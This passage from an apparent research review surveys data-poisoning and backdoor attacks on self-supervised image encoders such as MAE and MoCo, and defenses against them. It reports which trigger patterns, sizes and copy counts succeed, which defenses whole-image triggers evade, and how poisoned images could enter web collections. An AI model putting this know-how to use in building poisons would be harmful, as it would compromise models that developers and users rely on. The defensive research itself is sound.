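The squares alone lowered a clean model's accuracy by half a point or less. Other clustering models were also vulnerable. At a 10% poison rate on ImageNet-10, accuracy on triggered images was 28.8% for VTCC, 65.6% for SACC and 70.9% for PCLC. All three reached about 90% when trained and tested without triggers.

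These accuracy figures don't show how many images moved to the category whose square they carried. Clustering accuracy normally uses whichever pairing of clusters and categories gives the best score, which guarantees at least 10% for ten equal categories. The 9.3% score on STL-10 therefore suggests that the paper fixed the pairing beforehand, probably using ordinary images. At a 10% poison rate, STL-10 accuracy was only 10.4%, but the clusters still carried substantial information about the true categories (a normalized mutual information of 43.6 out of 100). The model may have kept many images of a category together but moved them into another category's cluster.

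A version that poisons only one category, which is closer to SSL-Backdoor, was much weaker. On ImageNet-10, accuracy fell from 89.3% on ordinary images to 80.5% when the square appeared on images from other categories. With the most effective of three squares, accuracy was still 73.2%. At the stated poison rate of 10%, the attacker would have had to patch all 1,300 images of the category.

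## Masked-image pretraining

Masked autoencoders (MAE) could be hard to poison for two reasons. They learn by predicting hidden parts of an image, so their loss never pulls the representations of two views together. They also hide 75% of each image, and the hidden part may include the trigger. MAE resisted patch attacks in early tests, but later studies found triggers that work on it.

### Fine-tuning complicates the first result

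Saha and colleagues tested their patch attack on MAE in 2022. Across ten pairs of category and trigger, false positives rose from an average of 13 with clean encoders to 82 with poisoned ones. Those 82 are about 1.7% of the images from other categories, compared with 9% for MoCo v2 and 29% for BYOL. The gas mask pair had the most false positives, 291 (6%). Accuracy on patched images averaged about 55% with both clean and poisoned encoders, so the poisons don't seem to have caused many misclassifications into other wrong categories either.

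However, Saha and colleagues fine-tuned the whole MAE network on 1% of the labels, because it performed poorly with a linear probe trained on them, while they kept the other encoders frozen. They acknowledge that fine-tuning, which can weaken a backdoor, might explain the low count, as might the lack of view alignment.

Tejankar and colleagues tested how fine-tuning affects a vision transformer (ViT-B) pretrained with MoCo v3 at the same 0.5% poison rate. False positives averaged 1,709 (35%) with a linear probe and 686 (14%) after fine-tuning. They also fine-tuned poisoned MAE encoders of the same size on 1% of the labels, which averaged 98 false positives (2%) for four of the ten categories. Fine-tuning therefore explains part of MAE's apparent resistance, but MoCo v3 still had seven times as many false positives after fine-tuning. The comparison is slightly uneven because they fine-tuned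 MAE for 90 epochs and MoCo v3 for only 30.

The fine-tuning recipe also affects the MAE count. Strong augmentations, such as mixing images together, lowered it from 98 to 63. Saha and colleagues used such augmentations and got an average of 68 for the same four categories. Using 10% of the labels instead of 1% lowered the count from 98 to 40, whereas with frozen encoders, more labels had made patch attacks stronger.

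### Results with a frozen encoder

Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, avoided this problem by training only the final layer for every method. *ASSET* introduces a way to detect poisons, but also reports how well each attack works without a defense. The ImageNet-100 experiments all used small vision transformers as encoders. Two attacks put a checkerboard or a colored square on half of the target category's images, and the third was CTRL at a poison rate of 1%. For the two patch attacks, the table shows how many of roughly 2,000 test images the patches sent to the target category. For CTRL, it shows the attack success rate (ASR).

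| Training method | Checkerboard | Colored square | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 168 | 141 | 25.0% |
| MoCo v3 | 67 | 119 | 23.6% |
| BYOL | 290 | 263 | 40.9% |
| MAE | 28 | 68 | 30.7% |

MAE had the fewest errors for both patches, so its resistance to them doesn't depend entirely on fine-tuning. Its encoders were also slightly more accurate than the others, so low accuracy can't explain the result, though it might for Jigsaw and RotNet. Still, the colored square caused 68 errors, compared with 5 for a clean MAE encoder.

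The CTRL attack worked better on MAE than on SimCLR or MoCo v3. Masking can't hide CTRL's trigger, which covers the whole image. MAE's standard training also leaves out the grayscale and blur augmentations that weaken the trigger in other methods.

On CIFAR-10, MAE resisted all three attacks better than the other methods did. CTRL's attack success rate was 15.9% against MAE and between 39.7% and 61.4% against the others. These figures are harder to interpret. Pan and colleagues list ResNet-18 as their CIFAR-10 network, but MAE normally needs a vision transformer, so the architectures may have differed. They also give CTRL's success rate against SimCLR as 61.4% in one table and 81.4% in another.

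In *An Empirical Study of Backdoor Attacks on Masked Autoencoders*, Zhuang, Xia and Li (2023) poisoned MAE's pretraining data with several common triggers. They too found that triggers covering the whole image work more easily than local ones. Patch size and how strongly they blended the trigger into the image also had a large effect.

### One patch or nine

Shen, He and colleagues (2022) published the most detailed study of patch triggers on masked-image methods, *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*. They tested MAE and CAE. CAE predicts visual tokens (codes representing small pieces of an image) instead of pixels. They pretrained both on a 20-category subset of ImageNet, with airplanes as the target class, then trained linear probes on the frozen encoders.

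One version of the attack pasted a single 50-pixel square at a random position, and the other pasted nine copies across the image. The nine-copy attack poisoned 4.5% of the dataset, nine times the rate in the tests by Saha and colleagues. Each of the 20 categories makes up about 5% of the dataset, so the attacker had to alter about 90% of the airplane pictures.

The table gives the share of triggered images that the classifier labeled as the target category, with clean and poisoned encoders.

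| Encoder and final task | One patch, clean | One patch, poisoned | Nine copies, clean | Nine copies, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, CIFAR-10 | 50.2% | 53.0% | 57.0% | 98.9% |
| MAE, STL-10 | 15.1% | 28.9% | 17.5% | 97.7% |
| MAE, same 20 ImageNet categories | 9.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% | 61.0% |
| CAE, CIFAR-10 | 28.3% | 26.6% | 34.5% | 52.0% |
| CAE, STL-10 | 11.7% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 15.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the patch sent half of the images to the airplane category even with a clean MAE encoder. Most of the 53.0% measured for one patch therefore came from the patch itself, and poisoning added only 2.8 points. On STL-10, poisoning added 13.8 points.

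With nine copies, poisoning added 42 points on CIFAR-10 and 80 on STL-10. In both cases, the increase equals about 97% of the images that a clean encoder would not have put in the target category. MAE can therefore learn a patch trigger from poisoned data.

The results for CAE are much weaker. Nine copies added 17 points on CIFAR-10 and only 3 on STL-10, so the evidence that poisoning compromises masked-image methods comes mainly from MAE.

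The small pretraining set also limits what these results show. On clean CIFAR-10 images, classifiers built on these MAE encoders were about 69% accurate, compared with 88% for one built on the publicly released MAE encoder. The nine-copy poisons are very conspicuous, because the squares cover 45% of a 224-pixel image if they don't overlap.

### Pattern, number, size and location

Shen and colleagues varied the attack on MAE to find out what makes it work, and the pattern of the trigger mattered most. Plain white squares scored below the clean baseline on all three tasks, with 7.2% against 13.4% on STL-10. Two of the colored squares that Saha and colleagues used reached about 98% on STL-10, and a third reached 62.7%.

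That third square had an ASR of 0% on CIFAR-10, where the clean baseline was 57.6%. Poisoning clearly changed how the encoder represents the square, but moved the images away from airplanes. Shen and colleagues do not explain the differences between patterns. White squares may do badly because plain white areas are common in ordinary photographs, so an encoder is unlikely to associate them with one category.

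Three of the nine copies were enough for an attack success rate of 96.0% on CIFAR-10. The size of each copy matters more than the number of copies. On STL-10, shrinking the nine squares from 50 to 30 pixels cut the success rate from 97.7% to 25.6%.

The position of a single patch made little difference. On STL-10, the ASR was 28.9% with the patch at a random position, 26.9% with it on the airplane and 26.7% with it at the center of the image. The nine-copy attack also worked with fewer poisoned images, reaching an ASR of 95.8% on STL-10 at a poison rate of 1.5%, or about 30% of the airplane pictures.

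### How often masking hides the trigger

Shen and colleagues suggest that a single patch does poorly because masking can hide it, and that nine copies get around this. The simplest version of the argument assumes that each copy fits inside one cell of MAE's grid and that MAE hides each cell independently with probability 75%. One copy then stays visible 25% of the time, and the chance that at least one of nine stays visible is

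$$1-0.75^9 \approx 92\%$$

MAE actually hides a fixed number of cells (147 of the 196 in a 224-pixel image), which raises this to 93%.

But the squares in these experiments are much larger than a cell. Each cell is 16 pixels wide, so a 50-pixel square usually touches 16 of them. The chance that at least one of those stays visible is

$$1-0.75^{16} \approx 99\%$$

The encoder therefore receives part of a single square almost every time, but almost never the whole square. On average, about four of the 16 cells are visible. Random cropping changes these figures because it can enlarge the square or cut it off.

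The attack also mostly failed with 30-pixel squares, which is further evidence that complete hiding of the trigger isn't the main problem. One such square usually touches nine cells, so some of it is visible about 92% of the time, and with nine copies some of the trigger is almost always visible.

Nine large squares can touch up to 144 of the 196 cells, so they may appear in about 36 of the 49 visible ones. They also make up 45% of the pixels that MAE has to predict, compared with 5% for one square. The extra copies probably help more by making the trigger a larger part of the task than by keeping it visible.

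### How prediction could link a trigger to a category

MAE can learn to associate two things in a picture because each helps it predict the other. Suppose the colored square appears only on airplane pictures. When a mask hides most of an airplane but leaves part of the square visible, the encoder can use the square to predict that the hidden area contains a wing or fuselage. Learning this association lowers the prediction error and could lead the encoder to give the square some of the same features as an airplane.

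*How Mask Matters* (2022) connects masked prediction to view alignment. It derives a lower bound on MAE's loss in terms of an alignment loss between the visible and hidden parts of an image, so a low prediction error implies good alignment. It also argues that when MAE has to reconstruct the same hidden part from two different visible parts, it implicitly pulls the features of those visible parts together, much as contrastive training does with two views.

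Simple algebra shows where the pressure comes from. Let $x_j$ be the pixels in cell $j$, and let $h_a$ and $h_b$ be the predictions for that cell under two masks that both hide it. Then

$$\|h_a-x_j\|^2+\|h_b-x_j\|^2 \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\|h_a-h_b\|^2$$

If one mask leaves the wing visible and the other leaves the square visible, the network has to predict the same piece of fuselage from each. Both predictions can be accurate only if they are close to each other. The two masked views resemble the pairs of crops that composite attacks rely on.

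However, the pressure is weaker than in contrastive training because the inequality applies to the decoder's predictions, while a classifier uses the encoder's features. The decoder could turn different features into similar predictions, so the features of the square and the wing needn't become as similar as the predictions.

*Understanding Masked Autoencoders From a Local Contrastive Perspective* (2023) also argues that MAE aligns features implicitly, but at the level of individual image patches. It notes that accounts based on aligning whole images depend on certain assumptions. If the alignment is mostly local, a small trigger might affect the features in its own area without much effect on the representation of the whole image. That would fit the weak results for single patches.

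### Objective, masking or evaluation?

Fine-tuning partly explains the low count in the 2022 test, since it removed about 60% of the false positives for MoCo v3. But it can't explain why patches also did poorly on the frozen MAE encoders that Pan and colleagues tested.

The remaining resistance is more likely due to the training objective than to the trigger being completely hidden. A contrastive encoder can match two views using one small square alone, but MAE must also predict the rest of the picture, so recognizing the square solves only a small part of its task. This would also explain why extra copies seem to help the attack so much more with MAE than with MoCo v3, where Tejankar and colleagues found that five copies raised false positives by only 17%.

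CTRL fits this explanation less well because its wave is so faint that predicting it correctly hardly lowers the error. CTRL may succeed on MAE because it changes every cell slightly, so the whole image carries the trigger when the encoder later processes it without a mask.

Masking could still contribute by breaking a patch into fragments. CAE is weak evidence against a large effect, since it hides only 50% of the image but was harder to poison than MAE. But Shen and colleagues trained CAE for half as many epochs as MAE, and CAE predicts tokens instead of pixels. A better test would be to train MAE on the same poisons at several masking rates and keep the encoder frozen during evaluation.

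An MAE encoder can hold a backdoor. In a separate experiment, Shen and colleagues used the BadEncoder approach, giving the attacker control of a finished MAE encoder. With masking turned off during the attack, the attack success rate was 96.5% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on STL-10. With masking on, it fell to 27.2% and 0%, but clean accuracy also fell to about 47%, so masking had disrupted the whole procedure, not just the backdoor.

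It is still largely unclear how well newer attacks work against masked-image pretraining. Chen et al. and Dai et al. compared only contrastive and non-contrastive methods in their main experiments. No published work seems to have tested poisoning on BEiT, which predicts visual tokens, or SimMIM, which predicts pixels with a very simple decoder. Testing composite poisons on these methods and on MAE would be especially informative, because a mask could leave the trigger visible while hiding much of the reference image beside it.

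## Removing poisons and repairing encoders

Most defenses against these attacks try to find the poisoned images and train a new encoder without them. Others change the training process, repair a trained encoder, or check its output. Few of the many similar tools for supervised classifiers work on self-supervised encoders.

### Why defenses for supervised learning fail

Many supervised defenses need labels. Activation Clustering, for example, splits each category's training images into two groups by their features and treats a lopsided split as a sign of poisoning. Tejankar and colleagues point out that an unlabeled collection has no categories to split.

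Labels alone wouldn't solve the problem. In a supervised patch attack, triggered images and clean images of the target category tend to form separate clusters because only the label connects them, but a self-supervised encoder can place both in the same region of feature space. SCAn, another supervised detector, tests whether a category's features form one group or two. Li and colleagues, who designed the CTRL attack, found that SCAn detected 97% of triggered inputs in a supervised patch attack but only 28% of CTRL's.

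Other supervised defenses look for training images whose loss falls unusually fast. Li and colleagues found that contrastive training lowers the loss on poisoned and clean images at similar rates, so this signal does little to distinguish them.

Supervised repair methods can also damage an encoder. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* applied two of them, I-BAU and SAU, to a CIFAR-10 encoder with a BadEncoder backdoor. On STL-10, the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 12.4% with I-BAU and 7.2% with SAU, but clean accuracy fell from 76.7% to 30.1% and 21.5%, respectively. The paper suggests that these methods, which resemble adversarial training, may harm the encoder's ability to extract features.

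### PatchSearch

PatchSearch, the 2023 defense by Tejankar and colleagues, needs neither labels nor trusted images. It does need an encoder that has already learned the backdoor, so the developer has to train twice:

1. The developer pretrains an encoder on the suspect collection and sorts the images into 1,000 clusters by their features.
2. For a given image, a method called Grad-CAM highlights the regions that do most to place it in its cluster. PatchSearch cuts out the 60-by-60-pixel patch with the strongest highlighting.
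3. It pastes this patch on 1,000 other images. The poison score is the number of those images that move into the first image's cluster.
4. It scores two images per cluster, discards the quarter of clusters with the lowest scores, and repeats until no clusters remain. On ImageNet-100 this means scoring only about 8,000 images, or 6% of the set.
5. It pastes the patches from the 20 highest-scoring images on training images and trains a small classifier to recognize the result. The developer removes every image that the classifier flags and trains a new encoder on the rest.

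The third step works because a trigger has an unusually large effect for its size. A patch showing a dog's ear rarely makes a picture of a laptop resemble a dog, but a trigger can move many unrelated pictures into one cluster.

On ImageNet-100, PatchSearch found 98% to 99% of the poisons. Of the images it removed, 48% to 60% were poisons and the rest were clean, but it removed at most about 2,400 of the 127,000 images. The table gives the average number of false positives among 4,950 patched test images. It includes i-CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one training image onto another.

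| Training method and poison rate | No defense | i-CutMix | PatchSearch | Both | Clean encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3, 0.5% | 1,709 | 242 | 40 | 19 | 27 |
| MoCo v3, 1% | 2,536 | 434 | 76 | 41 | 27 |
| MoCo v2, 0.5% | 703 | 124 | 37 | 29 | 35 |
| BYOL, 0.5% | 2,080 | 365 | 33 | 23 | 25 |

The search fails if the first encoder hasn't learned the trigger well. With BYOL, 99.5% of the 20 highest-scoring images were poisons, but with MoCo v2 only 52.5% were. Tejankar and colleagues therefore searched with a MoCo v3 encoder, then trained MoCo v2 on the filtered images. A method that is easy to poison is the better choice for the search, even if the developer plans to use another one for the final encoder.

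The defender doesn't know the trigger's size either. Tejankar and colleagues suggest trying several patch sizes and choosing the size whose poison scores vary most relative to their average. This reduced PatchSearch's false positives from 1,588 to 25 for a 75-pixel trigger and from 2,482 to 35 for a 100-pixel trigger.

PatchSearch removed about 6,000 images from a dataset without poisons, more than it removed on average from the poisoned versions. The 20 highest-scoring patches must have been ordinary image content, which the classifier would find in many pictures. Removing these images lowered accuracy only slightly.

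PatchSearch relies on the trigger being a patch smaller than the objects in the pictures, as Tejankar and colleagues acknowledge. CTRL and BLTO change nearly every pixel, so a 60-pixel patch would capture only part of their triggers. Both attacks should therefore be much harder to find with PatchSearch.

### Cluster activation masking

Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, replace the second step of PatchSearch. They argue that Grad-CAM often highlights the wrong region. Their method, PoisonCAM, covers a random 60-pixel square of the image and checks whether the image changes cluster. It does this 256 times per image and gives each pixel $p$ the score

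$$A(p)=\frac{\sum_j m_j(p)\,a_j}{\sum_j m_j(p)}$$

where $m_j(p)$ is 1 if mask $j$ covers the pixel and 0 otherwise. The value $a_j$ is 1 if the mask moves the image to another cluster. If the image stays in its cluster, $a_j$ is a number from 0 to 1 that increases with its distance from the cluster's center. A pixel's score is therefore the average effect of the masks that cover it, and the square with the highest total is the suspected trigger. The remaining steps closely follow PatchSearch.

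Qian and colleagues compared the two methods on the same ten target categories as Tejankar and colleagues, with MoCo v3 and a poison rate of 0.5%. They ran PatchSearch themselves with its official code. The table also includes the original PatchSearch results for this setup.

| | PatchSearch, original | PatchSearch, rerun | PoisonCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images removed | 1,567 | 12,808 | 1,571 |
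| Share of poisons found | 98.8% | 84.4% | 98.7% |
| Share of removed images that were poisons | 48.3% | 5.4% | 49.3% |
| ASR before defense | 34.5% | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| ASR after defense | 0.8% | 4.8% | 0.7% |

PoisonCAM's results are far better than those from the rerun of PatchSearch, but almost identical to those in the original PatchSearch paper. Whether PoisonCAM is the better method therefore depends on why the rerun did so badly, which isn't clear. In the rerun, PatchSearch failed mainly on a few categories. For laptops, it reduced the ASR only from 52.4% to 24.5%, whereas PoisonCAM reduced it to 2.4%. At the very least, PatchSearch seems less reliable than its original results suggest.

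Masking is also slow because the encoder has to process roughly two million altered images (256 masks for each of about 8,000 images), equivalent to 16 passes through ImageNet-100. PoisonCAM still looks for a small patch, so whole-image triggers should evade it too. Nobody seems to have published a test of either method against an attacker who designed the poisons to evade it.

### Larger crops and pasted images

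A developer can also make the poisons harder to learn by using larger crops. Composite attacks depend on one crop showing the trigger while the other shows the reference image. If every crop must cover at least 80% of a side-by-side composite, the crops can't separate the two pictures, because a crop that leaves out at most 20% of the canvas includes at least 60% of each half.

In the Noisy Alignment experiments, this minimum crop size lowered the ASR from 82.3% to 0.5%. It also lowered clean accuracy from 66.1% to 42.9%, because large crops of an image look so similar that the encoder can match them without learning much. Few developers would accept that loss of accuracy. The minimum probably wouldn't stop SSL-Backdoor or CTRL, since larger crops are more likely to keep a patch in both views, and CTRL's pattern is in every crop.

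The i-CutMix augmentation takes much less computation. It pastes a random crop from one training image onto another and adjusts the loss to reflect how much of each image is visible. In Tejankar and colleagues' tests, it reduced false positives by 82% to 86%. It also raised MoCo v3's clean accuracy from 70.5% to 75.6% but hardly changed BYOL's.

To find out why i-CutMix works, they varied what they pasted on the images in the Rottweiler experiment.

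| Augmentation | False positives | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 1,412 | 70.5% |
| i-CutMix | 268 | 75.6% |
| Pasted crops, ordinary loss | 104 | 71.4% |
| Black boxes | 1,333 | 71.5% |
| Boxes of random noise | 1,480 | 70.5% |

Covering part of the image with noise or black pixels gave almost no protection, so hiding the trigger some of the time isn't enough. Tejankar and colleagues think pasted crops force the encoder to use the whole image instead of one small patch. The adjusted loss mainly improves accuracy, and in this experiment the attack was weaker without it.

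Gaussian blur, which can defeat CTRL, leaves large colored squares recognizable, so it does little about patches.

### DIFT searches for dense groups

In *DIFT*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues look for poisoned images while the encoder is still training. They observed that these images have unusually similar features. After each pass through the data, DIFT measures the distance $d_k(x)$ from each image $x$ to its $k$th nearest neighbor in feature space. It treats the images with the smallest distances, which lie in the densest areas, as suspects.

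Some clean images also lie in dense areas, such as near-identical pictures of one object. To rule these out, DIFT uses ten clean example images from each category, called anchors. For each suspect it computes

$$\text{MinDist}(x)=\min_i \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\|x-a_{i,j}\|$$

where $x$ now stands for the suspect's features and $a_{i,j}$ for those of the $j$th anchor in category $i$. A clean image should be close to the anchors of some category, whereas poisons in these experiments were far from all of them. DIFT repeats the check as training continues and keeps only the suspects that appear each time. It then adds images that closely resemble them, because the earlier steps miss many poisons.

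After finding the poisons, DIFT briefly trains the encoder to push their features apart. It then removes the poisons from the dataset and finishes training. When Zhu and colleagues skipped the feature-separation step for SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the final ASR was 86.4%, so removing the poisons isn't enough to erase a backdoor that the encoder has partly learned.

The table shows the ASR of CTRL at a 1% poison rate. The two simpler defenses come from Li and colleagues. One finds poisons with DBSCAN, a standard algorithm for grouping nearby points, and retrains without them. The other also prunes the encoder by removing parts of the network that respond unusually strongly to small changes.

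| Dataset | Training method | No defense | DBSCAN and retraining | With pruning | DIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 99.0% | 47.4% | 13.1% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo | 97.8% | 51.9% | 14.6% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 98.4% | 52.4% | 27.7% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | SimCLR | 96.2% | 74.7% | 35.3% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | MoCo | 95.9% | 65.6% | 29.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | BYOL | 96.0% | 63.0% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
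| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 49.1% | 37.1% | 19.2% | 5.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | MoCo | 67.1% | 48.8% | 27.7% | 5.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 53.8% | 41.6% | 22.3% | 3.6% |

DIFT's rates on CIFAR-10 are below the usual chance level of 10%, probably because Zhu and colleagues left images of the target category out of the test.

All the defenses did worse on ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-10. DBSCAN and retraining cut the ASR roughly in half on CIFAR-10 but only by about a quarter on ImageNet-100. DIFT remained effective on ImageNet-100, but it left a higher ASR than on CIFAR-10 and lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 4 points instead of 2 or less. PatchSearch eliminated every poison on CIFAR-10 by removing the most suspicious tenth of the clusters, but it needed the extra classifier on ImageNet-100.

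DIFT's success seems to conflict with SCAn's failure on CTRL. Part of the explanation is that DIFT detects density, while SCAn detects separate groups. If the poisoned trucks formed a dense pocket inside the truck region, DIFT would detect them but SCAn might miss them. But this doesn't explain why the poisons were so far from the anchors of every category.

Trigger strength may explain this result. Zhu and colleagues appear to have made the trigger in the poisons twice as strong as in the original CTRL experiments, and a very strong trigger can move images out of the target region. A fainter trigger might therefore keep the poisons closer to clean truck images and make them harder for DIFT to separate.

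Zhu and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain the dense groups. One step of the proof bounds the average distance between two training examples by

$$(1-\gamma^2)D+\frac{\gamma^2 D}{C}$$

where $\gamma$ is the poison rate, $D$ is the largest possible distance between two inputs, and $C$ measures how strongly the trigger makes images alike. At a poison rate of 1%, $\gamma^2$ is 0.0001, so even an infinitely strong trigger lowers the bound by only 0.01%. The theorem therefore says almost nothing about realistic poison rates, and the case for DIFT rests on the experiments.

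The need for anchors is another limitation. Ten images per category is only 100 images for CIFAR-10, but someone has to know the categories and label the images. A developer who pretrains on a broad web collection may not have a list of categories. Zhu and colleagues also tested DIFT on SSL-Backdoor and CorruptEncoder and report that it worked, but they didn't include BLTO or Noisy Alignment. They don't describe a test against an attacker who spreads the poisons out in feature space.

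### Distillation on clean images

A developer who has only the finished encoder can train a new one to reproduce its features on trusted images. Since none of those images contains the trigger, the new encoder has little opportunity to copy the backdoor. Saha and colleagues proposed this defense along with the SSL-Backdoor attack.

The table compares their results for MoCo v2 at a 1% poison rate with those of PatchSearch, from Tejankar and colleagues. It gives trusted images as a share of ImageNet-100.

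| Defense | Trusted images | False positives | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1,683 | 50.1% |
| Distillation | 25% | 38 | 44.6% |
| Distillation | 10% | 45 | 38.3% |
| Distillation | 5% | 54 | 32.1% |
| PatchSearch | 0% | 50 | 49.4% |

Distilling on even the smallest trusted set removed nearly all the false positives, but the new encoder needs many more images to stay accurate. Distilling on a quarter of ImageNet-100, about 32,000 images, still lowered accuracy by more than five points. For patch triggers, PatchSearch is the better choice if the developer has the original training data.

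BLTO still has an attack success rate of 81% after distillation, possibly because its trigger also works on clean encoders. Such a trigger limits every defense that only removes poisons or their effects.

Fine-tuning the whole encoder on clean labeled images weakens the backdoor without removing it, and produces a separate encoder for each task. It works better combined with other defenses. When Tejankar and colleagues fine-tuned a MoCo v3 encoder that they had already protected with PatchSearch and i-CutMix, the encoder gave 17 false positives, and clean accuracy rose from 75.2% to 78.1%.

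### Repair through weight symmetry

The defense in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) changes the encoder's weights directly. It uses the fact that the neurons in a layer have no fixed order. For two layers with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, an activation function $\sigma$ and any reordering $P$,

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1x) = (W_2P^{\top})\,\sigma(PW_1x)$$

The reordered network has different weights but gives exactly the same output. The defense first makes a copy of the encoder with its neurons in an order as different as possible from the original. Both versions contain the backdoor. It then connects their weights, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, by a curve:

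$$\theta(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_A+2t(1-t)\,\theta_C+t^2\theta_B$$

The developer trains only the middle point, $\theta_C$, with the original self-supervised loss on a small set of clean images. Encoders along the curve have to work well on those images, but nothing in the training preserves the backdoor. For self-supervised encoders, the paper selects the point at $t=0.25$, which is a weighted average of the original weights (56%), $\theta_C$ (38%) and the reordered copy (6%).

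This first curve also lowers clean accuracy, so the defense reorders the selected encoder to match the original as closely as possible, trains a second curve between the two, and selects another point. It runs the whole procedure twice.

The table shows the paper's results for the defense on SimCLR encoders poisoned with CTRL, using 5% of the clean training data. Each cell gives ASR, with clean accuracy in parentheses. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers. SSL-Cleanse is an earlier defense that reconstructs a possible trigger and trains the encoder to ignore it.

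| Pretraining data | Test data | No defense | SSL-Cleanse | Weight symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 93.8% (84.7%) | 3.0% (80.1%) | 4.0% (82.3%) |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 62.6% (60.4%) | 0.2% (59.2%) | 7.4% (58.9%) |
| ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-100 | 42.5% (43.7%) | 1.9% (41.2%) | 0.2% (41.8%) |
| ImageNet-100 | SVHN | 90.8% (56.7%) | 10.0% (53.7%) | 1.2% (54.4%) |

Both defenses worked, and neither was consistently better. The reordering seems to matter, since an older method that draws a curve from the encoder to a lightly fine-tuned copy left an attack success rate of 44.6% on CIFAR-10 and 34.2% on ImageNet-100.

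The results table gives the poison rate as 5%, but the paper's description of the CIFAR-10 attack gives 0.5%. On ImageNet-100, a 5% rate would require poisoning five times as many images as the target category contains, so the lower figure is more plausible there.

The paper presents a proof that the reordering raises an upper limit on the loss for poisoned images. The loss itself doesn't have to rise with that limit, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the backdoor disappears.

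The defense also lowered the accuracy of clean encoders, by about 3 to 5 points after pretraining on CIFAR-10 and by 6 to 7 points after pretraining on ImageNet-100. This loss matters when a developer isn't sure whether an encoder has a backdoor, because the repair may be unnecessary.

This defense has been tested against an attacker who knows how it works. The attacker trains two sets of weights and the curve between them on clean and poisoned images, so that the backdoor works all along the curve, and then releases one of the endpoints. The paper reports that the defense still removed the backdoor. But this attacker controls training, which someone who only posts images can't do, so the test doesn't cover a data poisoner who designs images to survive the repair.

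### Comparing an encoder with trusted ones

Much of the team behind Noisy Alignment later developed a defense that leaves the encoder unchanged and checks its output. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that large encoders tend to represent images in similar ways even when different developers train them separately. If a suspect encoder represents a picture as a truck while trusted encoders represent it as a dog, the picture may contain a trigger.

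In the main experiments, the trusted encoders are DINOv2 and the image part of SigLIP 2, a model trained on images and captions. A transformer learns from clean images which outputs of the three encoders belong together. For a new image, it converts the outputs to vectors of equal length and computes a compatibility score

$$\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(h_s,h_k)+\beta$$

where $h_s$ comes from the suspect encoder, $h_k$ from trusted encoder $k$, and $K$ is the number of trusted encoders. Training sets the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It rewards high scores when all the vectors come from one photograph and low scores when they come from different ones. A low score at test time is a warning.

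A second version corrects the suspect encoder's output instead. It learns to remove random noise added to clean feature vectors, using the trusted encoders' vectors as a guide. At test time, it treats the trigger's effect as noise and moves the suspect encoder's vector toward one consistent with the trusted encoders' vectors.

Across seven attacks on a DINO encoder, the correction lowered average ASR from 99.18% to 3.43%. Average accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.60% to 66.49%, and clean accuracy was 77.47%, slightly higher than without the correction. Chen and colleagues also tested DeDe, which checks whether a decoder can reconstruct an image from its features. DeDe also lowered the ASR, but it eliminated most of the clean accuracy.

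For each of the seven attacks, which include SSL-Backdoor, CTRL, BLTO and Noisy Alignment, Chen and colleagues planted the backdoor by training a finished encoder further on poisoned images, with an extra loss to preserve its normal behavior. The experiment therefore doesn't test pure data poisoning. This difference helps explain the 99% average before the defense, far above what SSL-Backdoor or CTRL usually achieves through poisoning alone. Weaker backdoors might be easier to correct, but they might also disturb the features less and be harder to notice.

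The paper proves that, for an ideal score, the average gap between matching and mismatched vectors is at least as large as the information that the suspect and trusted encoders share. The proof defines mismatched vectors as those from two randomly chosen photographs. When a trigger makes the suspect encoder represent a dog as a truck, the two encoders' vectors resemble such a mismatch, but the proof doesn't cover triggers directly.

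Chen and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the defense and can plant the same backdoor in the trusted encoders. The ASR was 0% when all four trusted encoders were clean. It stayed at 0% when the attacker compromised only one encoder, unless that encoder was SigLIP 2, which raised the ASR to 25.7%. Compromising both DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 raised it to 70.3%, and compromising all four raised it to 100%.

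A data poisoner could do the equivalent by getting the same poisons into the training data of several encoders, which is possible if their developers collect images from the same websites. A trigger that also works on clean encoders, as BLTO's can, could also be a problem, because the trusted encoders might make the same mistake as the suspect one. The defense did better than the alternatives on ordinary adversarial perturbations, but the perturbations still succeeded 36% of the time on average.

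The defense requires a lot of computation. Each test image must pass through the trusted encoders as well as the suspect one, and the correction then takes 20 steps by default. The correcting transformer has roughly 340 million weights, judging by its width and depth, which is about four times as many as the encoder it protects. A developer who trusts DINOv2 or SigLIP 2 could use one of them instead, unless existing classifiers depend on the suspect encoder or it handles specialized images better.

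## How realistic poisoning of web-scale image collections is

Experiments on these attacks and defenses use small datasets that already contain the poisons. *DEFUSE* (August 2026), which introduces a defense, still tested an image-only encoder with 650 poisoned images in ImageNet-100, about as many as Saha and colleagues patched in their first experiments. A real attacker has to get images collected, get enough of them past curation and guess which category will matter. Once the system is built, the attacker also has to get the trigger into its input.

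### Getting images into a collection

The maintainers of many large image collections publish only web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures. Anyone who gains control of a listed address can therefore supply a different picture from the one the maintainer saw.

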